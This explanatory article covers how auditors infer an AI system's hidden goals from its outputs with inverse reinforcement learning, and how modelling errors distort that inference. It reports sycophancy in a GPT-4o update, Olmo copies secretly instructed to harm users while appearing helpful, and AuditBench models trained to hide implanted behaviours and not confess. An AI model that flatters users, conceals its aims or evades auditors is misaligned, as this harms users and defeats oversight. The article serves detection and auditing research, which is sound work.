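# Inferring an AI system's hidden goals from its outputs, and how modelling errors limit the inference

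## What does it mean to infer an AI system's goals from its outputs?

Inferring an AI system's goals from its outputs means working backwards from what the system produces to the aims that would make those outputs likely. Researchers mostly do this with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that use observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to outcomes the system favours. Inference is needed because developers don't write goals into a modern language model. They choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers, and nobody can simply read any resulting aims off those numbers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field still has no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act on their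 own.

An assistant that answers questions from the public might have one of two hidden goals, accuracy or the user's approval. An observer who cannot look inside it sees only whether it corrects a user's false statement or goes along with it. A correction is weak evidence that the goal is accuracy, because an assistant that aims for accuracy can miss a mistake, and one that aims for approval will correct people who like being corrected.

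OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that "aimed to please the user" by flattering them, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after releasing it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) treats a model's reliability and its users' approval as separate measurements. This separation makes sense because people can like an agreeable reply even when it skews their judgement.

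A real assistant may also fit neither of the observer's two hypotheses. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models defer to a user's false beliefs even when no approval is at stake, and that the internal components behind this deference also help models revise their answers in light of new information generally. On their account, the model gives the user's word too much weight as evidence. Most people read this deference as a bid for approval. An observer choosing only between accuracy and approval would probably also conclude that the model seeks approval, and would be wrong about why it defers.

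### The parts of the inference

The hidden parameters, written θ, are the unobserved quantities that the observer assumes govern what the system does. In the example, θ has two possible values, accuracy and approval, but in practice it is usually a list of weights. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) converts each text output into a list of numerical features and defines the output's reward as the weighted sum of those features, so inferring the goal means inferring the weights. In the example, each of the assistant's replies would then have two features, how accurate it is and how much it pleases the user, with θ = (1, 0) for pure accuracy and θ = (0, 1) for pure approval. Mixtures are also possible, but the example omits them for simplicity.

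Let R(y; θ) be the reward function, where y is the output, in this example either "corrects" or "goes along". Under the accuracy goal, correcting a mistake gives a reward of 1 and going along gives 0. Under the approval goal, the reward is how pleased the user is with the reply.

A policy, written π(y|s), gives the probability with which a system chooses each output y in each situation s. For a language model, there are two common ways to define the situation and the choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the choice, so a single reply is a long chain of choices. Bou and colleagues treat the prompt as the situation and the entire reply as one choice. Their definition is much easier to work with, but it ignores anything a system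 might do over a long exchange. The assistant example uses their definition. The situation is "the user has made a mistake", and an assistant whose goal is accuracy might have a policy of correcting the mistake with probability 0.8.

That policy describes one system with one goal. The observer does not know the goal, so they need to know what outputs each candidate goal would produce. The observation channel, p(y|θ), gives the probability of each output y for each value of the hidden parameters θ. Suppose an approval-seeking assistant in the same job would correct 60% of mistakes, because its users are mostly engineers checking their figures, who mildly prefer to be corrected. The probability of "corrects" is then 0.8 under the accuracy goal and 0.6 under the approval goal.

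A behavioural model is an observation channel stated as a rule, one that turns any reward function into a policy. The simplest rule says that the system always picks the output with the highest reward. This is too strict for most purposes, since a single missed mistake would rule out accuracy altogether. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list two softer rules that, with strict optimality, make up the standard set. One of them, maximal causal entropy, describes a system that seeks reward while keeping its choices as random as it can. The other, Boltzmann rationality, makes better choices more likely, with a probability that grows exponentially in their value. For a one-step choice it reads

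π(y) = exp(β R(y; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(y′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available outputs y′ and the number β sets how reliably the system picks the better one. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. With only two outputs the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward between them. Statisticians know this logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model, and Bou and colleagues use it to compare pairs of replies. Setting β = 1.4 reproduces the assistant's numbers. Accuracy puts a gap of 1 between correcting and going along, which gives 0.80. If the engineers' mild preference for correction amounts to a gap of 0.3, approval gives 0.60.

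The observer has only a learned channel, q(y|θ), which is an estimate of the true channel fitted to data. One way to get it is to train test assistants with known goals and count how often each kind corrects a mistake. Knowing the goals matters because, as Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate solutions always remain when the reward function and the behavioural model are learned together from one stream of behaviour. Suppose the observer tries the test assistants on volunteers who happen to resent correction, and the approval-seeking assistants correct only 30% of mistakes.

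| Hidden goal | True chance of a correction, p | Observer's estimate, q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Approval | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The second row is a case of misspecification: the observer's model of how goals produce outputs differs from the true one. The observer's mistake is about the users, and has nothing to do with how the assistant works. The usual measure of its size is the KL divergence,

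KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

which is zero only when the two distributions agree. It gives the average amount, per output, by which the true log-probability exceeds the estimated one. For the accuracy row it is zero. For the approval row, with natural logarithms, it is 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19.

The prior is the observer's probability for each value of θ before seeing any outputs, perhaps one half each for accuracy and approval. The posterior is the probability after seeing them, which by Bayes' theorem is proportional to q(y|θ) times the prior. A correction therefore raises the observer's probability for accuracy, because the learned channel q makes corrections more likely under accuracy (0.8) than under approval (0.3). The observer doesn't have the true channel p and must use q instead, so an error in q carries over into the posterior.

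### Three things people call the goal

An AI system's "goal" can mean the objective developers trained it on (the base objective), any objective it has internally (the mesa-objective), or the reward function that best describes its behaviour (the behavioural objective). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses these terms.

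Their example of how the training objective and the internal one can differ is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The training procedure rewards reaching a door. An agent that internally seeks red things scores just as well, and nothing in the training mazes would reveal the difference. If that agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it heads for the red objects. The same could happen to the assistant. Its developers might reward answers that human raters judge accurate, and training might leave it with an internal objective of pleasing whoever is reading.

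Training might also leave a system with no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues attribute a mesa-objective only to systems that search through possible outputs for ones that score well on an internally represented criterion, and many trained systems may not do this. By contrast, one can ascribe a behavioural objective to anything. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimising for it, and it is true but useless to say that the cap's objective is to behave exactly like a bottle cap.

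Outputs are direct evidence only of the behavioural objective, which Hubinger and colleagues define as what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover. That definition leaves open whether the method allows for mistakes, which actions it counts as available, and how it breaks ties between reward functions that fit equally well. Two observers who choose differently can attribute different behavioural objectives to the same system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits the system. That seems too strong if it means that all attributions are equally good, since some fit far better and predict new behaviour where others fail. But it does mean that an inferred goal is incomplete without the behavioural model used to infer it.

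Inferring the training objective from outputs requires the further assumption that training worked, and for the reason the developers intended. Inferring an internal objective is harder still. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system that lacks the ability to do a task can look just like one that lacks the goal, and that a system with misaligned goals may behave well when good behaviour serves those goals. In a milder case from their experiments, the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate small grid mazes to a goal square, and some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A reward function that gives keys a small weight would fit this behaviour, but so would a model that has no interest in keys and a habit of treating them as useful, perhaps learned from text about games in which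 keys open doors. The moves alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internal activations for this kind of reason.

### From shoppers to language models

People were inferring goals from choices before AI existed. The economist Paul Samuelson pioneered revealed preference theory in 1938 to infer what consumers prefer from what they buy, since nobody could measure their satisfaction directly. Economists later extended this approach to people who consider the future when making a series of choices, and called the extension dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews that work alongside inverse reinforcement learning, its machine-learning counterpart.

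In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version of the problem, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to find rewards from which to build capable artificial agents. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that the same behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. To choose among these, they preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

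Seven years later, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir gave a four-state example in which high reward at any of three states would explain the same behaviour. They concluded that the answer to an IRL problem should be a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. To compute this distribution, they treated the observed actions as evidence and modelled behaviour with an exponential rule of the Boltzmann kind. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case, which returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, provided the observed behaviour is optimal and completely known.

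Most work on inferring rewards from behaviour has studied people, often to teach a machine their skill. Skalse and Abate observe that for imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches what the demonstrator wanted, so long as the copy performs well. It matters a great deal when the purpose is to understand an agent's motives, as it is in the work on AI systems. In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained language models to avoid toxic text, treated the models' replies as expert demonstrations, and tried to recover the reward used in training. Bou and colleagues then used a Bayesian version of the method so that an auditor could see how many different reward functions remained plausible.

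An AI system's goals are in some ways easier to infer than a person's. An observer can ask the system the same question a thousand times, or train copies with known goals to measure how goals affect outputs. But behavioural models of people draw on decades of psychology, and there is no reason to expect those models to apply to a language model.

### Three ways to be wrong

The observer may have seen too few outputs. Three corrections in a row happen about half the time with the accuracy-seeking assistant and about a fifth of the time with the approval-seeking one, so even an observer with the true channel should not be confident of the goal after three. This error shrinks as outputs accumulate. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the limit of infinite data, where only the other errors remain.

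Different goals may produce the same behaviour. If the engineers valued correction enough to put the approval gap at 1 instead of 0.3, an approval-seeking assistant would correct 80% of their mistakes, exactly as an accuracy-seeking one does. The hidden parameter would then not be identifiable from those data, meaning that no number of exchanges, even observed through a perfect channel, would help the observer tell which goal the assistant has. Watching the assistant with users who hate being corrected might distinguish the two goals.

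The observer's model of how goals produce behaviour may also be wrong. Suppose the assistant seeks approval and corrects 60% of the engineers' mistakes, but the observer expects 30% from an approval-seeker and 80% from an accuracy-seeker. The KL divergence of the real behaviour from the observer's prediction is about 0.19 for approval and about 0.10 for accuracy. The evidence therefore wrongly favours accuracy, and more outputs of the same kind make the observer surer of it. Better data on how goals produce behaviour would help, but Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioural model with no misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains. They therefore ask how sensitive the inference is to errors in the model. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model yields a mostly accurate reward function, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight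 error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

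## How does an observer turn outputs into a belief about goals?

The observer turns outputs into a belief about goals by applying Bayes' theorem to the learned channel. With two candidate goals, this means multiplying the prior odds by how many times more likely the outputs are under one goal than under the other.

Suppose the assistant now serves the general public, who mildly dislike being corrected. If that dislike amounts to a reward gap of −0.3, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.4 gives an approval-seeking assistant a 40% chance of correcting a mistake. An accuracy-seeking assistant still has an 80% chance. Assume for now that the observer has both figures right.

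The observer watches the assistant respond to ten users' mistakes and correct seven of them. An accuracy-seeking assistant would produce that exact sequence of replies with probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.0017, and an approval-seeking one with probability 0.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 0.00035. Both numbers are small because any exact sequence of ten replies is improbable, but the observer updates only on their ratio, which is about 4.7. An observer who began with even odds now has odds of 4.7 to 1, or a belief of about 83% that the assistant seeks accuracy. An observer who began at 20% ends at about 54%.

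### Evidence adds up in log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log [P(accuracy | outputs) / P(approval | outputs)] = log [P(accuracy) / P(approval)] + Σ log [q(yᵢ | accuracy) / q(yᵢ | approval)].

The left side is the log-odds of accuracy after seeing the outputs, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before seeing them. Each output adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

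| Reply | Chance under accuracy | Chance under approval | Ratio | Added to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | +0.69 |
| Goes along | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | −1.10 |

Seven corrections add 4.85 and three failures subtract 3.30, which leaves 1.56, the logarithm of 4.7. A failure changes the observer's belief more than a correction, because an accuracy-seeking assistant rarely goes along with a mistake.

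Adding up the evidence from separate replies is valid only if the replies are independent once the goal is fixed. Replies to ten users with unrelated questions may be close to independent, but ten attempts at the same question are not. An assistant that has learned the wrong boiling point for ethanol will miss that mistake every time, whatever its goal. An observer who counts ten such misses as ten separate pieces of evidence will overstate their weight tenfold.

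Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, computed this sum for real outputs. In a hidden instruction, Amram told one copy of the language model Olmo 3 that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity and should act helpfully. Another copy had a secret wish to become the user's closest friend, and a third had no secret. Amram removed any suspicious replies, then used Olmo's base model, the version trained only to predict text, to compute the log-probability of each remaining reply after a written description of each kind of assistant. The difference between two of these log-probabilities is the amount a reply adds to the log-odds. One bland answer about a lazy member of a group project added 0.7 to the log-odds of secret harm over secret friendship, about as much as a single correction in the table.

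Summed over thirty answers, the estimated log-odds of a harmful secret versus no secret were higher for the harmful copy than for the ordinary one in 94% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked which instruction had produced each answer. So evidence too weak to notice in one answer can become useful when added up over many. However, this result doesn't show that the totals are correct log-odds, because doubling them all would rank the copies equally well.

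### The standard channels

The update used assumed figures of 80% and 40%. The standard channels derive such figures from a reward function. For a system that makes several choices in a row, let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing optimally from then on. An optimal system chooses only actions that maximise Q\*. A Boltzmann-rational system follows the same exponential rule as before, with Q\* in place of the one-step reward, so π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q\*(s, a)).

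This rule has an odd consequence. The system chooses imperfectly now but values each action as if all its later choices would be perfect. Maximal causal entropy removes the inconsistency by building the later randomness into the values:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V_soft(s′)],
V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a)),
π(a|s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)]).

Here s′ is the next situation and E[·] is an average over the possible next situations. For example, a system might face a fork where the left path leads to one prize worth 1, and the right path leads to a choice among three prizes worth 1 each. A Boltzmann-rational system takes each path half the time, because the best prize on each path is worth the same. A system with maximal causal entropy goes right 75% of the time, because it favours keeping its options open. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule for a system with maximal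 causal entropy would conclude that the system likes something about the right-hand path.

The two rules match when there is only one choice to make, as when an observer treats a whole reply as a single action. They differ when the observer treats each word as a choice, because some openings leave many more good continuations than others.

The Bradley–Terry channel applies to pairs of outputs. With φ(y) for the list of numerical features of a text and θ for the reward weights, it reads

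P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)])),

where α plays the part of β. Bou and colleagues take y⁺ from a model after training and y⁻ from the same model before training, both in answer to the same prompt. Nobody chose between these two texts. The formula was built for a judge comparing items, and here it stands in for whatever training did to the model's habits, which is a fairly large assumption to make at the outset.

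Exponential rules are popular partly because they are convenient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Boltzmann form satisfies Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This property can cause errors when the options are pieces of text. If the accuracy-seeking assistant has two equally good ways to word a correction and one way to go along, the formula gives correction a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.80, though the goal is the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative from marketing research, in which people always pick the option that seems best but perceive each option's value with random error. The paper also argues that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice.

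There is a better reason to expect an exponential rule in some language models. Developers often train a model to maximise reward minus a penalty, λ times the KL divergence from a reference model, so that its text does not drift too far. The policy that does this best is

π(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp(R(y)/λ) / Z(s),

where π_ref is the reference model's policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Sun and van der Schaar use a simpler exponential form, without the reference model, to rewrite a difference in reward as a difference in log-probability. An observer with access to a model's probabilities could therefore read relative rewards off them, if training had reached the optimum. The reference model matters here. An observer who leaves it out will mistake habits that the model had before this training for goals that the training gave it.

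### A whole posterior or a single best guess

So far the observer has considered two pure goals, but a real system might mix them, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on approval. The reward gap in favour of correcting is then w − 0.3(1 − w), and the Boltzmann rule gives a chance of correction that rises from 40% at w = 0 to 80% at w = 1.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight under which the observed outputs are most probable. For seven corrections in ten, it is w = 0.70. A full posterior, starting from a prior that treats all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, puts 90% of its probability between about 0.15 and 0.95, and gives roughly a one in three chance that approval has the larger weight. The earlier figure of 83%, calculated from the same ten replies, assumed that the assistant had one of two pure goals. An observer who forgets this restriction will think the evidence is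 stronger than it is.

A maximum-likelihood estimate can come with error bars. Sun and van der Schaar explain that, with many comparisons and a correct model, the estimate scatters around the true weights in a bell curve, which is narrower when the likelihood has a sharper peak. With few comparisons and many features, some weighting of the features may score every y⁺ above its y⁻. Doubling those weights then always makes the data more probable, so no finite best estimate exists. A prior that favours small weights, such as the Gaussian centred on zero that Bou and colleagues use, prevents this.

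The maximum margin method does not use probabilities. It looks for weights of limited size under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. When behaviour is inconsistent, the answer depends heavily on how the margin is defined. The strictest version maximises the smallest margin across the replies. Because the assistant sometimes corrected and sometimes went along, the smallest margin is largest when the two score equally, at w ≈ 0.23. Averaging the margin over the ten replies gives w = 1 instead. Neither version estimates how often an assistant with a given goal slips, and without that estimate there is no principled way to weigh seven corrections against three failures.

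### Where the channel comes from

The simplest way to get a channel is to assume most of it, as Bou and colleagues do when they take text features from a fixed encoder and fit only the reward weights. They acknowledge that a weak encoder can hide the structure an observer is looking for. *IR³* (2026) instead recovers a separate neural network that computes the reward. A network can represent rewards that a weighted sum of features cannot, but it also lets more candidate rewards fit the same outputs.

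In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a Boltzmann channel to the moves of GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They gave each square a value, computed as a weighted sum of features from the model's internal activations, and assumed that the model tends to step towards the square with the higher value. In situations not used for fitting, the channel predicted 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. It predicted 29% of the moves that the researchers forced before any reasoning. The same method recovered much more structure from the moves of an optimal planner. A channel that fails to predict more than half of a system's actions may still indicate its preferences, but it only weakly supports any particular set of weights.

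When the observer instead trains reference systems with known goals, like the test assistants described earlier, sampling error is easy to control. For example, 100 test replies are enough to estimate a correction rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. It is harder to justify the assumption that a system with an unknown goal behaves like a reference system with the same goal. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), gives some reason to doubt this. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

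An automated investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80% of its runs on the document-trained models when it had a tool that made them continue raw text. On models trained on conversations, the tool helped modestly, and most of that gain disappeared under the tougher training against confession. If the same hidden behaviour is easy to find after one kind of training and hard to find after another, the outputs differ too, and a channel learned from the first kind of model could mislead an observer studying the second. The benchmark does not estimate a channel, so it does not test this directly.

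Amram's method needs no reference systems, only a description of each candidate goal and a base model. It assumes that the base model and the system under study associate the same turns of phrase with a goal. This seems to hold surprisingly well across model families, since a Qwen base model could also detect Olmo's secret intention to harm. But the intentions came from written instructions. A goal acquired in training might appear differently in outputs, or might not match any description the observer thought to write.

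### Neural networks as channels

Physicists and neuroscientists often have a simulator but no formula for the probability of its outputs. Simulation-based inference handles this case by training a neural network on simulated examples. The observer repeatedly draws a value of θ from the prior and runs the simulator with it, collecting many pairs of θ and output. For AI goals, the simulator would be a procedure that gives a system the goal θ and collects its replies.

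*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) describes three things the network can learn from these pairs. Neural posterior estimation trains it to map outputs directly to a distribution over θ, by minimising the average of −log q(θ|y) over the simulated pairs. In the assistant example, the observer would pick a goal by coin toss, collect ten replies from an assistant with that goal, and repeat. Given seven corrections in ten replies, a perfectly trained network would return 83%.

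Neural likelihood estimation learns the channel q(y|θ), and the observer then applies Bayes' theorem. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell true pairs of θ and y from pairs matched at random. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and the classifier assigns probability d that a pair is true, then d/(1 − d) estimates p(y|θ)/p(y). The observer multiplies the prior by this ratio to get the posterior.

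For inferring goals, the last two have a practical advantage. A network trained on single replies can handle any number of independent replies, because the observer multiplies the results. A network that estimates the posterior directly needs training examples with ten replies each to judge ten replies. It also has the training prior built in, while an observer with a learned likelihood can change the prior later. But the posterior network gives its answer immediately for each new system.

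All three need a great many examples. Deistler and colleagues use 1,000 simulated throws to learn how the distance a ball travels depends on one number, the angle of the throw. *AuditBench*, a large collection for its field, has only 56 models. Giving a model its goal through a written instruction would make examples easier to produce, but it assumes that an instructed goal looks like a trained one. The networks are also unreliable outside the range of their examples. Deistler and colleagues warn that a network may respond to a strange output with a spurious posterior instead of a very uncertain one.

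### Planners that run out of time

Boltzmann-rational systems know the value of every situation, and they make mistakes by sometimes acting against that knowledge. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an agent that fails because planning is hard. The agent draws a random limit on how many situations it may consider. It searches for a route to its goal, usually exploring the most promising situations first, and stops when it reaches the limit. It then carries out the partial plan it has and plans again from wherever that leaves it. The observer cannot see the plans, so the posterior for a goal sums over all the plans the agent might have had. The researchers approximate this sum with a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a plan, and reweight the guesses as the agent moves.

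The difference matters most when a plan fails. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people an agent in a maze that uses up its key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem and then cannot open the second. As soon as the first door opened, people were confident that the agent wanted the red gem. At that point, the Boltzmann channel lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. An agent that had worked out the value of every situation would hardly ever waste its key, so under that channel, wasting it is evidence that the agent never wanted the red gem. More generally, an observer who overestimates a system's abilities will mistake incompetence for a sign of different goals.

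The limited planner does worse on some measures. When the mistakes were slips in single actions, it matched human judgement slightly less well than the Boltzmann channel did. In the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared it with a Boltzmann observer that could see the whole route in advance when calculating values. Three quarters of the way through, the limited planner ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases and the Boltzmann observer in 80%, although the limited planner gave the true goal a higher probability. When the Boltzmann observer could not see the route in advance, its calculations failed to converge. One reason to model limited search is that the observer has less to compute.

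Language models probably don't fail like either kind of agent. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Neither random slips nor a short search budget describes that very well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a channel for people who depart from the best choice in systematic ways, and something similar may suit a language model with fixed quirks. The paper also points out that a model of behaviour cannot recover an unknown reward if it cannot explain what someone does when the reward is known, and this applies to every channel.

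### A written reward function as evidence

An observer can infer goals from more than movement or speech. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons and even switching a robot off as choices that reveal a reward function. The earlier *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to writing a reward function, arguing that a robot should treat the function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it.

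Their channel gives the probability that a designer with true weights w\* writes the weights w̃ after thinking about a training environment M:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the route the robot takes in M when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that route. A designer is likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example the designer thinks of grass and dirt but forgets that lava exists. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't care about it would write the same rewards with the same probability. The written reward therefore adds nothing to the log-odds between them, and the robot should stay as unsure about lava as it was before. Robots that planned for the worst case under this posterior mostly avoided lava in simulation, while robots that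 took the reward literally often drove into it. The same caution would keep them away from an unexpected pot of gold.

The formula is hard to use because its probabilities must sum to one over every reward function the designer might have written, and scoring each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited set of alternatives or pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces. The channel also assumes that the designer's errors are random. An auditor who applies this method to an AI system infers the developer's goal, which the system may not have learned in training.

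### When the posterior is too hard to compute

With two goals, the observer can finish the update on paper. With hundreds of reward weights, a Gaussian prior and a Bradley–Terry channel, the posterior has no simple formula. Variational approximation replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family. Bou and colleagues use Gaussians in which every weight has its own mean and variance and no two weights are correlated, a choice known as mean-field. Writing r(θ) for the approximation and D for the data, they maximise

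L(r) = E_r[log P(D|θ)] − KL(r ‖ prior).

The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Since log P(D) = L(r) + KL(r ‖ posterior), and log P(D) does not depend on r, raising L(r) brings r closer to the true posterior.

Ignoring correlations between the weights can make the observer badly overconfident when the goals are hard to tell apart. Suppose accuracy and approval usually rise together in a system's replies. The observer can then estimate the sum of the two weights well, but not the split between them, and the weights might have a posterior correlation of −0.9. If the true posterior is Gaussian, the mean-field approximation gives each weight only 19% of its true variance. The observer wants to know the difference between the weights, and the approximation gives that difference only a tenth of its true variance. The observer's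 standard deviation for the difference is therefore about a third of what it should be.

Bou and colleagues also split their data into five rounds and use the approximate posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They treat a shrinking posterior as a sign that ambiguity is falling. Exact updating would give the same posterior in five rounds as in one, but mean-field updating may give a different one because each round discards correlations that the next would have used. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from the approximation.

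Sampling from the posterior avoids restricting it to a simple family of distributions, but it can fail in other ways. Deistler and colleagues show a case in which a network had learned the likelihood well, but a badly tuned sampler still returned the wrong posterior.

A similar problem can arise when computing the channel's probabilities. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) infer where a simulated drone is heading by using a path-planning program as the channel. The program makes thousands of hidden random choices, so the exact probability of a path can't be computed in practice. They estimate it by guessing those choices, with a neural network if speed matters. They show that a single-guess estimate of the log-probability is too low, on average, by exactly the KL divergence from the distribution of guesses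 to the true distribution of hidden choices. More guesses reduce the error. An error that is the same for every goal cancels in the log-odds, but an error of 0.5 per output for only one of two goals shifts the log-odds by 5 over ten outputs, more than three times the evidence in the assistant's ten replies.

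## Which goals would look the same even to an observer with a perfect model?

Two goals look the same to an observer with a perfect model if they lead the system to behave identically, because further outputs cannot distinguish them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each standard behavioural model, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. For a Boltzmann-rational system, all the reward functions consistent with its behaviour rank every policy in the same order, so it hardly matters which one the observer picks. For an optimal system, they agree on which policies are best but can disagree about almost everything else.

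The reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the situation s, the action a and the next situation s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1.

### Three changes that preserve the ranking

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′), with c > 0.

An assistant that gets a reward of 10 for a correction and 0 for going along ranks policies exactly as one that gets 1 and 0. Scaling the rewards does change how a Boltzmann-rational system behaves. With β = 1.4, doubling the reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a correction from 80% to 94%. But the system's choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so an observer who doesn't know β cannot tell a system with larger rewards from one that makes fewer mistakes.

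Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation and changes the rewards to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the assistant can correct a mistake at once or ask a clarifying question first. Only a correction earns a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The situation after the question has a potential of 2, and the start and end of the conversation each have a potential of 0.

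| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 1.8 |
| Correct after asking | 1 | −1 |
| Total for asking, then correcting | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The system gains γΦ when it enters a situation with potential Φ and loses Φ when it leaves one step later, so the two cancel once the loss is discounted by γ. A proof by Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts, given in Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025), shows that every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, the potential of the starting situation. An assistant with the shaped rewards therefore behaves exactly like the original, even though those rewards seem to describe one that likes asking questions and dislikes correcting people afterwards. An observer can't interpret the reward for a single step in isolation.

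Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the interaction never ends, but in a conversation that can end, it can change which behaviour is best. For example, a bonus of 0.5 per step would make asking first worth 1.85 and correcting at once only 1.5, so the assistant would start to prolong conversations.

Redistribution over next situations changes the reward for particular outcomes of an action but keeps the average:

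E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where the average runs over the next situations S′ that may follow. Suppose that 75% of users thank the assistant for a correction and 25% argue. A reward of 1 for correcting, whatever the response, has the same average as a reward of 0 when the user gives thanks and 4 when the user argues. An assistant that cares about accuracy and one that enjoys arguments would then correct equally often. Redistribution can also assign any reward at all to outcomes that never happen.

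Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. The changes are therefore harmless only in the environment where the observer watched the system. If half of users argued, the reward for arguments would average 2 per correction, while the reward for correcting would still average 1. Shaping also stops being harmless if the discount rate changes. For any γ below 0.8, asking first earns more under the shaped rewards in the table, while correcting at once still earns more under the original rewards.

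Even a tiny change in the environment can matter. With rewards of 276 for thanks and −824 for an argument, the average reward falls from 1 to −10 if the share of users who give thanks falls from 75% to 74%. Skalse and Abate show that, however small the change, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include some that disagree as much as possible about the new environment. This is a worst case, and few observers would give much prior probability to rewards of 276 and −824. A prior that favours small weights would nearly exclude them.

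### Why mistakes reveal the whole ranking

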